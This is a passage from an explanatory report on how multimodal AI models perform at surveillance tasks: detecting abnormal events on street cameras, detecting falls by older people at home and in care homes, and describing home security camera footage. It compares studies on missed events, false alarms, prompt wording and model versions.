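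| System | Normal footage from the street | UCF-Crime, ROC-AUC | StreetScene, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAD | No | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| EventVAD | No | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| VADTree | No | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| VERA | No | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Contextual GMM | Yes | – | 0.67 |
| MLLM-EVAD | Yes | – | 0.67 |

VERA scored zero, but it labelled every frame normal, so all the frames tied, and the usual rule of counting a tie as half would give it 0.5. That is still no better than chance, even though VERA had used the abnormal test videos to learn its questions. MLLM-EVAD also relies on a multimodal model, but it compares new activity with descriptions of what is normal on that street. Local footage therefore seems to have mattered more than whether a system contained a language model.

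The change of camera explains only part of the drop. StreetScene's abnormal events include jaywalking and illegal parking, and no model can tell from general knowledge where a particular street allows parking. The same systems might well notice a fight on that street. Jones also helped to create StreetScene, and the team favours detectors built for one scene. The winners' score of 0.67 is itself modest.

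Other tests have applied a prompt written for one video collection to another, instead of moving a detector to a new camera. Zou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting*, gave the open multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B a few questions about visible actions, such as whether people were attacking or restraining each other. On UCF-Crime, the model scored 89.9 per cent with questions written for that collection and 81.9 per cent with questions written for XD-Violence. On XD-Violence, using the UCF-Crime questions lowered its score from 90.3 to 87.1 per cent. These losses are far smaller than those of the scene-trained detectors, although both collections mix many places and share several kinds of violence.

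Zou and colleagues also wrote questions from only seven of UCF-Crime's 13 crime types. With these questions, the model caught 75 per cent of the videos of those seven types and 61 per cent of the videos of the other six. With a vague question about abnormal events, it caught 44 and 31 per cent. The gap is about 13 points in both cases, so the other six types were probably harder to recognise, and leaving them out of the questions seems to have lowered detection only a little.

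The balance between misses and false alarms transfers less well to a new camera. The best ShanghaiTech prompt in the test by Yao and colleagues caught 53 per cent of the abnormal three-second clips there but only 11 per cent on CHAD, even with CHAD's own event types added, and F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.20. The best CHAD prompt transferred much better, with an F1 of 0.48 on CHAD and 0.51 on ShanghaiTech for two-second clips. An operator could not have told from the wording of the two prompts which one to trust on a new camera.

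### Describing the place and the time

If a multimodal model lacks local knowledge, the obvious remedy is to supply it. Kim and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe the place, the time of day and what normally happens there, based on the first, middle and last frames of a video. The model then uses that description to score the video for abnormality. It also scores a version with coloured boxes around tracked people and objects, while a language model scores a summary of events in the order they occurred. The system averages the three scores.

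With 256 frames per video, the ROC-AUC for whole UCF-Crime videos rose from 88.4 per cent for a single direct question to 92.9 per cent. On UBnormal, a collection of computer-generated scenes, it rose from 58.7 to 71.6 per cent. For yes-or-no decisions, Kim and colleagues used 32 frames and counted a video as abnormal if any of the three judgements was "abnormal". Sensitivity on UCF-Crime rose from 51 to 69 per cent, but false alarms also rose, from none to about seven in 150 harmless videos. On UBnormal, sensitivity rose from 20 to 30 per cent, so the system still missed most of the events.

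Little of this gain came from describing the place and the hour. The judgement based on that description alone was as sensitive as the direct question on UCF-Crime and three points more sensitive on UBnormal. Accepting any one of three answers raises sensitivity almost automatically, so three differently worded questions might have produced part of the gain. The description corrected the false alarm over the car park at night, because the model then treated moving cars as normal there. It could not help in a video where the incident fell between the sampled frames.

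The model also works out this context from the picture, which often doesn't contain enough information. *Out of Context* (2026) gives the example of a museum visitor and an after-hours intruder, who can look identical. An operator could add the opening hours to the prompt, which is easier than retraining a conventional detector, but Kim and colleagues did not test giving the model information from outside the picture.

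Existing multimodal models do poorly even when the context is visible. *CueBench* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,950 online videos covering 32 kinds of event, 14 of which can be normal or abnormal depending on the circumstances. For example, crossing the road is normal at a zebra crossing on a green light, and climbing a cliff is normal with safety gear. A model that Yu and colleagues trained on such examples beat existing models by more than 24 per cent on average, although the training videos covered only 440 of the 1,443 combinations of event, scene and detail in the test. Training can evidently teach general rules of this kind, but it would not teach a model local rules, such as where residents of one street may park.

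### Darkness, distance and blurred faces

A camera that worked in the afternoon can produce images at night that are as unfamiliar to the system as those from a new camera. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered still pictures of one person outdoors at 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres and asked whether anybody was visible. They tested 17 multimodal models, none of them large, and the conventional detector YOLO11x. The table gives average accuracy over the three distances for four of these systems.

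| System | Day | Night | Simulated night vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 99% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98% | 79% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 64% | 76% |
| YOLO11x (conventional) | 78% | 55% | 57% |

All four systems lost more than 18 points in the dark. Night vision recovered some of the loss for three of them but made Qwen2.5-VL-7B slightly worse, so a camera's night mode should be tested separately. Distance affected the conventional detector most. In daylight, its accuracy fell from 95 per cent at 5.4 metres to 53 per cent at 23 metres, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B was still 94 per cent accurate.

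The comparison favours any system that tends to answer yes, because every picture contains a person and "no" is correct only when a human viewer could not make them out. A system that always answered yes would be right about every daytime picture. The test therefore measures missed people much better than false alarms in an empty yard. Detecting a person is also easier than recognising what they are doing. When Yee and colleagues asked the models to identify the action, every model did worse at 5.4 metres than the one untrained person who tried the same task.

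Results on real footage suggest the same thing, but less clearly. Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on UCF-Crime, which includes some extremely poor footage, and on a sharper set made up of the better UCF-Crime videos and others from a website. The model's F1 for spotting abnormal videos was 40 per cent on UCF-Crime and 79 per cent on the sharper set. The videos differ in more than sharpness, so picture quality may explain only part of the gap. F1 for naming the type of crime was 48 per cent on both sets.

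*Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (2026) likewise attributes many confusions between burglary and other crimes to dark scenes. The study uses CLIP, which matches pictures with text but does not write answers. According to *RobustA* (2025), artificial fog cut the score of a conventional audio-visual violence detector from 78.4 to 58.7 per cent. Weather and calibration also caused problems for the conventional detectors in French stations.

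Operators sometimes degrade the picture on purpose, as TfL did when it blurred passengers' faces. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such changes on four small multimodal models, using RWF-2000, a collection of real fights and harmless scenes. Blurring faces lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. Replacing whole bodies with artificial ones lowered it by 4 to 11 points, partly because the artificial bodies changed from frame to frame. Face blurring also raised the false-positive rate of all four models, although Benschop and colleagues ran each test only once. Gemma-3-4B flagged 20.5 per cent of the harmless clips with faces visible and 31 per cent with them blurred, so an operator who tests on clear footage and then switches the blurring on could get about 50 per cent more false alarms.

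## How well do multimodal models detect falls at home?

An older person who falls may be unable to get up and lie on the floor for hours before anyone comes. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year, mostly in Cambridge. Of the 66 who fell, 53 needed help to get up at least once, and 20 spent an hour or more on the floor. Such a "long lie" can cause pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia and pneumonia. People who had one were also more likely to have a serious injury, although an injury can cause a long lie as well as result from one.

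Most of these people had a call button. In 141 falls, a person with a button was alone and could not get up, and in 113 of those falls (80 per cent) they did not use it. The button also went unused in 37 of 38 long lies. Some people had left the pendant on a chair or bedside table. Others were wearing it but wanted to get up by themselves or feared ending up in hospital. People with severe cognitive impairment were the most likely to have a long lie. An automatic alarm could help those who cannot press a button, but it would also call for help when people had decided not to.

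### Why staged falls mislead

Real falls are hard to record. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) estimated that capturing 100 of them would take about 100,000 days of recording. Developers therefore usually test on falls staged by volunteers, who are mostly young and healthy, know they are about to fall, and often land on a mat.

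Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published fall-detection algorithms on data from 29 real falls, nearly all by patients with a brain disease that causes frequent falls. The algorithms were conventional software that used motion sensors worn on the body, not cameras. On average they caught 57 per cent of the falls, and the best caught 83 per cent. They raised between 3 and 85 false alarms in a day of monitoring. One of the 13 had earlier caught every staged fall in its developers' own test, with 0.6 false alarms a day.

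Training on more realistic staged falls may help. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (2017) describes a worn sensor whose software was trained on laboratory falls designed to match the circumstances in which older people usually fall. It detected eight of ten real falls and raised 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour, or roughly one to four a day. Ten falls are too few for a firm estimate of the detection rate.

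Camera-based detectors also do worse on real falls than on staged ones. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional detector on one collection of staged falls at a time, then tested it on other footage from the same collection and on web videos of genuine accidents. When it was trained on the Le2i collection, its F1 for falls dropped from 1.00 on the staged footage to 0.59 on the accidents. When it was trained on UP-Fall, F1 dropped from 0.73 to 0.17. Staging is only part of the reason, since many of the accidents also happened outdoors and in front of a moving camera.

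### A thermal camera in the laboratory

The most detailed test of a multimodal model for this purpose is by Junca and Junca, whose bedroom prototype sends one short thermal clip per request to Gemini 3.8 Flash. They first tried the same request on public laboratory recordings of six adults, aged 27 to 37, acting out 15 kinds of fall in front of a thermal sensor with only 32 by 24 pixels and no microphone. They located each landing by hand and cut a clip from three seconds before it to six seconds after, which gave 438 clips of falls. They cut another 563 clips without a fall. The clips skipped the event gate, so the model received every fall, including any the gate would have missed.

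Without any training on the task, the model detected 97 of 140 falls (69 per cent) by two people whose recordings the developers had not inspected while writing the prompt. Across all six people it detected 67 per cent, ranging from 49 to 83 per cent for individuals. It flagged none of 499 harmless clips, even though 315 of them showed somebody lying on the floor and getting up, which could easily cause a false alarm.

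These figures leave out the recordings of falls from a bed. The model missed all 24 of those falls and raised 12 false alarms when people lay down on the bed. At this resolution, a body on the bed and a body on the floor beside it are only a few rows of pixels apart. These errors are a serious problem for a bedroom alarm, since older people often fall at night and next to furniture.

In 87 of the other 135 misses, the model described a deliberate movement, such as crouching or sitting down, in its written reasons. The staging probably caused some of these errors, because the performers got up within seconds, as people do after a controlled movement. The model caught 77 per cent of falls when the performer was still on the floor at the end of the clip, and 62 per cent when the performer was already up, so it might do better with a resident who cannot get up. But it did worst with slow falls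 from a crouch and with falls from a chair, and real falls by older people tend to be slower than staged ones. The laboratory figure could therefore be too low or too high for a real home.

### The same system in an occupied bedroom

At home, the prototype raised no false alarms on 395 clips from 76 hours of ordinary life, which puts the upper bound on its false alarm rate at 1.2 a day. It detected four of the nine staged falls that ended in view of the camera. Junca and Junca compared it with two conventional detectors built on the laboratory recordings. One is a rule that raises an alarm when the top of the largest warm shape drops by a set amount within 1.5 seconds and stays down. The other is a set of decision trees that uses 23 measurements of that shape and was trained on recordings of the other four people in the laboratory.

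| System | Laboratory falls caught | Harmless laboratory clips flagged | Visible home falls caught | Hidden home falls caught | Ordinary home clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prototype's prompt | 69% | 0% | 4 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 395 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, one sentence removed | 83% | 0% | 9 of 9 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 73 |
| Descent rule (conventional) | 94% | 1.1% | 7 of 9 | 13 of 15 | 76 of 395 |
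| Decision trees (conventional) | 100% | 1.1% | 6 of 9 | 8 of 15 | 45 of 395 |

The laboratory columns cover the two people set aside for testing, without bed falls. "Hidden" falls ended behind the bed or below the picture.

The conventional detectors were clearly better in the laboratory, but their false-positive rates rose more than tenfold in the bedroom. The rule-based detector raised 23.9 false alarms a day there and the tree-based one 14.2, which few households would put up with. Choosing a system from the laboratory results alone would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for this room.

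The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conventional detectors. They worked from a coarser version of the home footage than the model did, and nobody adjusted them to the room. An installer could have raised their thresholds or trained them on a few days of ordinary activity there. More elaborate conventional detectors can also do much better, as a care-home trial below shows.

The sensitivity figures from the bedroom are weaker evidence than the false-alarm figures. The camera had a view of most of the floor on only one of the eight days, and team members staged every fall, though all were much younger than the people the product is for. The study did not measure how many falls fail to open the gate, so the share of all falls that lead to an alarm could be lower than the figures in the table. Junca and Junca founded the company that is developing the product and that paid for the study.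 They published the laboratory clips and every answer the model gave on them, so others can check the laboratory results.

The prototype also failed to flag people who were already on the floor, a weakness that matters more for long lies. The model flagged none of 22 clips that began with somebody on the floor after a staged fall, including some from a simulated long lie of about 20 minutes. It was following its prompt, which covers only whether somebody has collapsed. If the system misses the fall itself, it won't flag the person later, however long they stay down. Junca and Junca suggest adding a separate question about whether anybody is on the floor now, and for how long.

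### What one sentence in the prompt changed

With the previous prompt, the model reported most of the staged falls that ended out of view, but it also reported people who lay down on the floor on purpose. The developers therefore added the prompt's last sentence, about people who go out of view.

The model applied the new sentence very literally. Four of the five visible falls it missed ended at the edge of the picture, and it treated the person lying there as having left the view. Including hidden falls, it missed 20 falls for which it had received a clip. It attributed 17 of these to the person going out of view, and in 16 of them its explanation described somebody losing their balance or collapsing. The model had evidently recognised most of these falls but answered "no fall" because of the new sentence.

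Removing that sentence, and changing nothing else, raised sensitivity in the laboratory from 69 to 83 per cent. At home, the model now caught all nine visible falls and 13 of the 15 hidden ones. Including the two hidden falls that never produced a clip, it caught 22 of the 26 staged falls, up from 4.

The known drawback of the shorter prompt was that the model also flagged both clips in which somebody deliberately lay down on the floor. A resident who exercises or prays on the floor could set off such an alarm every day. The effect on other false alarms is less certain, because Junca and Junca tested the shorter prompt on only 73 of the ordinary clips, which stand for about 14 hours of the recording. None of them set off a false alarm, but with so little footage the true rate could still be as high as six a day. An older model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, flagged four of the 499 harmless laboratory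 clips when it used the shorter prompt, and one ordinary bedroom clip in which somebody was moving the camera.

The wording of the prompt therefore sets the operating point, as a threshold does in a conventional detector. A threshold is easier to manage, because lowering it can only add alarms. The effect of a sentence in the prompt also depends on the room. The sentence about going out of view does little harm if the camera is high on a wall and covers the whole floor, but it disables much of the alarm if the camera is behind a bed. Junca and Junca recommend asking the model only for observations, such as where the person ended up and whether the landing was visible, and leaving the decision to ordinary code. An installer could then set the code to treat a collapse behind the bed as a fall in one room and ignore it in another.

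A new version of the model can also change the balance between missed falls and false alarms. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 86 per cent of the laboratory falls, Gemini 3.7 Flash 80 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 69 per cent. None of them flagged a harmless clip, so in this test the newer versions missed more falls without reducing false alarms. If a provider replaces the model automatically, the alarm could lose a fifth of its sensitivity without the operator changing anything.

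### Picture, sound and repeated requests

Cheaper thermal sensors have fewer pixels. To imitate them, Junca and Junca averaged neighbouring pixels in the laboratory recordings. Sensitivity fell from 69 per cent at 32 by 24 pixels to 48 per cent at 16 by 12 and 34 per cent at 8 by 6. In the bedroom, the model detected none of the nine visible falls at the lowest resolution. False alarms hardly increased, with two in 182 harmless laboratory clips.

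Some of this loss may again be due to the prompt. At 8 by 6 pixels, a person near the bottom of the picture is a few warm blocks and looks much like somebody leaving the view. The model's output gave leaving the view as the reason for rejecting 132 of the laboratory falls, compared with 35 at full resolution. Nobody tested the coarse pictures with the sentence removed from the prompt. Real low-cost sensors produce noisier pictures than this averaging does, so their results would probably be worse.

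Sound helped most when the landing was out of sight. With the previous prompt, the model caught 10 of the 15 hidden falls with sound and 5 without it. But it also flagged both deliberate lie-downs with sound and neither without, so the model may take a thud from a harmless movement as evidence of a fall. With the current prompt, removing the sound cut the number of visible falls caught from four to two. Differences of one or two falls mean little, and with the previous prompt the model caught one more visible fall without sound than with it. A microphone also records conversations, which the prototype sends to a commercial provider along with the heat picture.

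Repeating a request shows how stable the verdicts are. In the laboratory, two identical runs gave the same verdict on 95.9 per cent of the clips, and nearly all the changes were on clips of falls. At home they agreed on 118 of 121 clips, or 97.5 per cent, which sounds better but is not. Almost every home clip gets the answer "no fall", so two runs would agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

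κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The first run flagged four home clips and the second flagged three, so the agreement expected by chance is (4 × 3 + 117 × 118) ÷ 121², or 94.38 per cent. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, is then (97.52 − 94.38) ÷ (100 − 94.38) = 0.56, compared with 0.90 in the laboratory. Five of the nine visible falls were caught by at least one run, but only two were caught by both.

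An operator can use this instability by sending every clip twice and raising an alarm if either answer is "fall". In the laboratory, this raised sensitivity from 67 to 72 per cent with no false alarms on the 499 harmless clips. It doubles the cost and gains much less than removing the sentence did.

When the service works, the delay matters less than the missed falls. The prototype typically takes a little over half a minute from a fall to the model's response. *Fall incidents unraveled* (2013), a study of 26 real falls by three frail older people, reports that staff took eight minutes on average to respond to a call alarm. Another half a minute would make little difference to somebody who would otherwise lie on the floor for an hour. An outage is more serious, because the prototype asks through a loudspeaker whether the person is okay only after the model has responded. While Gemini 3.8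 Flash was slow or failing to respond, the older Gemini 3.7 Flash still responded within ten seconds, so a second model could serve as a backup.

### Ordinary video of falls

Multimodal models learn mostly from ordinary video, so thermal images may put them at a disadvantage. Schneider and colleagues tested two open models with eight billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, on their web videos of genuine accidents. The models had to assign each two-second clip one of 16 labels, such as "walk", "fall", "fallen" and "lying". They recognised 85 and 88 per cent of the falls but also labelled about a fifth of the other clips as falls. Both models had an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.66 for a conventional detector roughly a hundredth of their size, trained on staged and computer-generated falls.

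These falls are unscripted, but people tend to post spectacular accidents, such as falls from a height or during sport, and the collection includes only clearly visible falls. An 85-year-old sliding off the edge of a bed would probably be harder to detect.

Both models did much worse at recognising people who had already fallen. They identified only a fifth of the "fallen" clips. In the staged UP-Fall recordings, they labelled at least 95 per cent of such clips "lying", the label for somebody who has lain down on purpose. In a care home, that mistake would leave a long lie (a long time on the floor after a fall) undetected. It may often be impossible to tell the two apart in a two-second clip, because the clip may not show how the person came to be on the floor.

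Schneider and colleagues' tests of different prompts suggest that a model can make this distinction without special training, although they conclude that it needs such training. When they added definitions of the labels to a basic prompt, the share of "fallen" clips that Qwen3-VL-8B recognised rose from 14 to 37 per cent, and its F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.45. The best conventional detector that had not trained on genuine accidents reached an F1 of 0.42. Even with the definitions, Qwen3-VL-8B missed more than 60 per cent of the "fallen" clips. Schneider and colleagues left the definitions out of their main comparison because adding them lowered average accuracy over all 16 labels, but an operator who cares about long lies might well prefer the prompt that includes them.

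Other prompt changes moved the balance between misses and false alarms, much as they did in the bedroom. A longer description of the task raised the share of falls caught from 85 to 95 per cent, but it also raised the share of other clips wrongly labelled as falls from 24 to 44 per cent.

Training on other people's falls also helps. Ryu and Jung (2026), in *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, combined nine collections of fall videos, at least seven of them staged. They trained three multimodal models on eight collections and tested them on the ninth, repeating this for each collection. The average ROC-AUC rose most for Qwen, which had started lowest, from 0.82 to 0.91. It rose from 0.88 to 0.95 for LLaVA and from 0.94 to 0.96 for InternVL.

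The number of errors depended heavily on the alarm threshold, as Ryu and Jung found. The models also sometimes reported a new fall when the person was still on the floor from the last one. This counts as a false alarm in the test, but in a home a repeated alarm could be useful if nobody had responded to the first. The models can also be trained further on clips from the new site, but even the smallest set that Ryu and Jung tried, five clips with a fall and five without, would first require recording five falls there.

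Only one of these tests used falls by patients, and those falls were recorded in hospitals. In *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring*, Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2026) gave three Gemini models 38 clips of real falls and four clips without a fall. All of the researchers work or have worked for LookDeep Health, whose cameras recorded the falls.

| Model | Real falls caught | Harmless clips flagged | Average error in the time of the fall |
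|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 of 38 (84%) | 1 of 4 | 20 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 of 38 (68%) | 0 of 4 | 9 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 of 38 (45%) | 0 of 4 | 2 minutes |

Here too the newest model missed the most falls, although Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which belong to the same generation, also differed a good deal. The models that missed many falls tended to miss the less obvious ones, such as slow falls and falls in which the patient was leaning on the bed. The test provides almost no evidence about false alarms, because a model that flags none of four harmless clips could still have a false-positive rate of 60 per cent. The comparison also leaves out clips for which any of the three models returned no answer, but a live system would have to deal with those.

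### Trials that counted real falls

The longer trials in care homes used conventional detectors. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, monitored seven residents of a Japanese home for people with Parkinson's disease and similar illnesses. A ceiling camera measured distances with infrared light. Software tracked 18 points on the resident's body and raised an alarm when their movement looked like a fall. Two researchers then watched all 6,272 hours of recordings without knowing which falls the system or the staff had reported.

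Of the 74 falls found in view of the camera, the system caught 39 (53 per cent) and the staff recorded only 21 (28 per cent). A detector that misses nearly half of all falls can therefore still improve greatly on ordinary care. A trial that relied on incident reports would have missed most of these falls. The developers updated the software after the first four residents, and it then caught 23 of 34 falls (68 per cent). The later falls were by different residents, so the update may not explain the higher rate.

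Precision was 45 per cent, which implies about 47 false alarms, or one per room every five or six days. It was this high only because these residents fell often, about once every three and a half days of monitoring. In the 30-room home from the earlier example, with 54 falls a year, the same error rates would produce five false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 70 would be correct.

The bedroom prototype raised no false alarms in 76 hours, but a detector with the false-alarm rate that Kamo and colleagues measured would have a 57 per cent chance of doing the same. The prototype's test was too short to show whether its rate is lower.

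*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (2025), a review of studies in hospitals and care homes, found no convincing evidence that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. Of the nine studies that counted falls, only one reported a significant reduction. Most of the systems were conventional ones, such as pressure sensors and depth cameras. An alarm that goes off after a fall cannot prevent it, but it can bring help sooner, so the time people spend on the floor is a fairer test.

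*Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* (2021) describes a ten-month study at six Californian homes for people with dementia, where the company SafelyYou installed bedroom cameras with conventional fall detection. The alerts were associated with shorter times on the ground, but the study was observational, so other changes at the homes may have contributed. The cameras did not cover the residents' private bathrooms, where a fall alarm would need a sensor that takes no pictures.

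## How do multimodal models judge what home security cameras see?

Many people install home cameras to watch a front door, a driveway or a pet. These cameras used to send alerts such as "motion detected". Multimodal models now describe the footage in sentences, which people use to decide whether to worry.

Amazon's camera company Ring sells a feature called Video Descriptions. According to Ring's *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)*, a vision-language model describes the first few seconds of each motion event, so that the alert can go out before the event ends. Google uses its Gemini models for the same job on Nest cameras, and its *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* gives the example "dog barking and digging in garden", where the old label would have been "animal detected". Subscribers also get a daily summary and can search old footage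 by asking questions. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* that the descriptions can now mention sounds such as breaking glass and footsteps. The camera must already be recording because of movement, a person or some other visible trigger, so a scream out of view may produce no description.

Such an alert can go wrong in several ways. The model may mistake a raccoon for a bear. It may identify the raccoon correctly but misjudge whether the household needs to know about it. Or it may recommend the wrong response, such as calling the police about somebody who is waiting for the door to open. These errors need different remedies. A sharper camera might help the model recognise the raccoon, but it cannot show whether the person at the door lives there.

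### Brake lights and raccoons

In 2026, the Wall Street Journal collected examples of mistaken alerts from home security cameras in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima carried as *Security cameras are failing spectacularly at common sense*. A woman in Houston was at work when her Wyze camera alerted her that her neighbour's house was on fire, but it had detected the brake lights of the neighbour's car. The same camera later reported a tornado, which was a reflection in her window. A Ring customer on Long Island received an alert about a dark bear, which was a raccoon. He had doubted that it was a bear but worried that it might be a person of about that size. In Florida, a Blink camera reported a brown bear in the yard, which was the camera's owner sweeping in brown clothes.

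Ring's support page lists poor light, fast movement, overlapping activity, bad weather and distance as common causes of wrong descriptions. Most of these are ordinary conditions for a camera pointed at a driveway at night. They don't explain every wrong description, since the woman in brown was presumably moving slowly and close to her own house.

A description can also be correct but leave out what matters. When a man in Maine stood in front of his Blink camera wearing a horror-film clown mask, the alert read "A person is standing on the porch and looking around." Amazon designed Ring's descriptions to be short and cover only the main subject and its action, which makes them quick to read but leaves little room for details such as a mask or a crowbar.

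These cases show that errors happen, but not how often. Wyze has more than 13 million users, and Ring and Blink have over 100 million active devices, though Ring did not disclose how many use AI. At that scale, even a very rare error would produce many stories. A Wyze founder told the newspaper that the descriptions are usually accurate but gave no figure, and the Ring and Google support pages give no error rate either.

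### Judging 1,203 home videos

*SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well multimodal models judge home footage. The researchers, some of whom worked at Wyze, searched YouTube for alarming events, with phrases such as "package theft", and for ordinary ones, such as "squirrels in the yard". They found 8,611 videos, removed edited and irrelevant ones by hand, and kept 1,203, averaging about 20 seconds each.

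Annotators labelled each video as normal or abnormal with the help of a list that the team had drawn up from a user study and refined with smart-home experts. It covers seven categories:

| Category | Normal, for example | Abnormal, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A scheduled delivery | Loitering, forced entry, "unusual attire" |
| Wildlife | Squirrels and birds | Raccoons, snakes, any wild animal indoors |
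| Pets | Play in a safe area | A pet left outside alone for a long time |
| Babies | Sleep in a safe place | A baby near stairs with no adult |
| Children | Play in a permitted area | A child wandering outdoors alone |
| Older people | Walking or resting | A fall, a distress signal, abuse |
| Other | Trees moving in the wind | Storm damage, falling objects |

Many households would disagree with parts of this list. For example, a cat alone outside counts as abnormal because it could get lost or hurt. An owner whose cat goes out every day would soon switch that alert off.

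The annotators could not agree on 91 videos, usually because the footage lacked context. Zhao and colleagues labelled these "vague abnormal" and scored them as abnormal, so a model that answered "normal" was marked wrong even when some annotators had also judged the video normal. There was no "vague normal" label. The published scores imply 649 abnormal and 554 normal videos in total, so a system that flagged every video as abnormal would be right 54 per cent of the time.

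The team tried five ways of prompting. The simplest was to ask directly whether the video contained anything abnormal. A step-by-step prompt defined the task and asked for a description and a reason before the verdict. One longer version added three written examples, and another added the full list of normal and abnormal events. The last was a chain of requests, described below.

| Model | Direct question | Step by step | With examples | With full list | Chain |
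|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 72% | 73% | 74% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57% | 74% | 76% | 74% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 73% | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 70% | 68% | 67% | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 69% | 68% | 72% | 71% |
| VILA-13B (open) | 46% | 68% | 67% | 66% | – |

The figures are for accuracy, the share of all videos judged correctly. Models with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of error. With the direct question, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught only 26 per cent of the abnormal videos and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the normal ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 81 per cent of the abnormal videos but wrongly flagged about 42 per cent of the normal ones. These false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and sensitivity. VILA called every video normal. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much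 better.

#### The chain of rules

In the chain, a model first condenses the full list into ten short rules, such as "Identify pets outdoors without their owner." The model then judges the video with the step-by-step prompt. Finally, it receives its answer and the rules, and changes the verdict if a rule applies. This step changed the verdict on the cat from "normal" to "abnormal".

Averaged over the five commercial models, the chain was 11.6 percentage points more accurate than the direct question. The step-by-step prompt alone accounted for 6.4 points of that gain, and the rules and the second look added the other 5.2.

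They also added false alarms. All ten rules describe something to flag and none describes something to ignore, so the second look is much better suited to adding alarms than to withdrawing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 60 per cent of the abnormal videos with the step-by-step prompt and 82 per cent with the chain, but its false-positive rate rose from 14 to 25 per cent. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash caught many more events with almost no increase in false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 25 per cent, a camera that recorded 30 harmless clips a day would produce seven or eight false alarms.

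The rules come from the annotators' own list, so they partly reveal to the model how the test will be marked, as did the event types that Yao and colleagues added to their prompts. Using the rules is legitimate if a household agrees with the annotators about cats and raccoons, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that users could write their own rules.

On the 91 ambiguous videos, "accuracy" is the share that a model flagged. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 81 per cent with the chain, but it also flagged about half of the normal videos. Excluding the ambiguous videos would raise the best overall score only from 79 to 81 per cent. Disagreement between models was a better guide to difficulty than the ambiguous label. The three best models agreed on 781 videos and were right on 91 per cent of them. On the other 422, the majority verdict was right on only 64 per cent.

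#### Errors in the descriptions and the reasons

Zhao and colleagues read the models' answers for 100 videos and identified five kinds of failure. Models misinterpreted events, left out the important one, invented things, lacked context or returned no answer. GPT-4 then sorted the answers for the whole collection by comparing them with the annotators' texts. Annotators had produced these texts by correcting drafts from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the comparison may slightly favour that model.

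The descriptions contained more mistakes than the reasons, perhaps because they were longer, but the reasons more often lacked context. A dog leaping at a man may be playing with its owner or fighting off an intruder, and a model can describe the scene correctly without knowing which. Zhao and colleagues propose recognising familiar faces. That would probably help with residents, but it would also mean scanning the face of everyone who comes to the door.

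### Learning what is usual at one address

Ring tries to make up for missing context by learning each camera's routine. Ring (2026) announced AI Unusual Event Alert in January, and the feature is still in beta. It compares the type of activity in the video description with the camera's recent history and sends a notification only if the event departs from the pattern. Ring gives the example of a pack of coyotes in a yard where they do not normally appear. The owner can read why the software marked an event as unusual.

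This returns to the oldest meaning of "abnormal", which is "rare". It handles the cat well, since daily outings soon become routine, but it may miss a danger that repeats itself, such as a toddler who wanders onto the drive every afternoon. It could also trigger an alert for a cousin's first visit in years.

Errors in the description also affect what counts as unusual, so a raccoon described as a bear will probably qualify. It is harder to notice when the system treats an unusual event as routine. If a burglar walks calmly to the door and forces it 20 seconds later, the description of the first few seconds may resemble that of a delivery, and the owner may receive no notification. The recording is still saved, but someone has to look for it. Ring's sister brand Blink also relies on comparing descriptions. According to Amazon's *Blink Introduces Single Event Alert*, the software merges alerts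 that seem to belong to the same activity, which could hide a second visitor who arrives just after the first.

Google lets users name the event they care about, but its support page lists no comparable alert for unusual events. In May, it launched a feature that lets users set a sentence such as "Raccoon near trash bin" as the trigger for an automation on other devices in the house (Google, 2026). In June, it added an option to enter a pet's name and type to reduce misidentifications.

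### Should the police be called?

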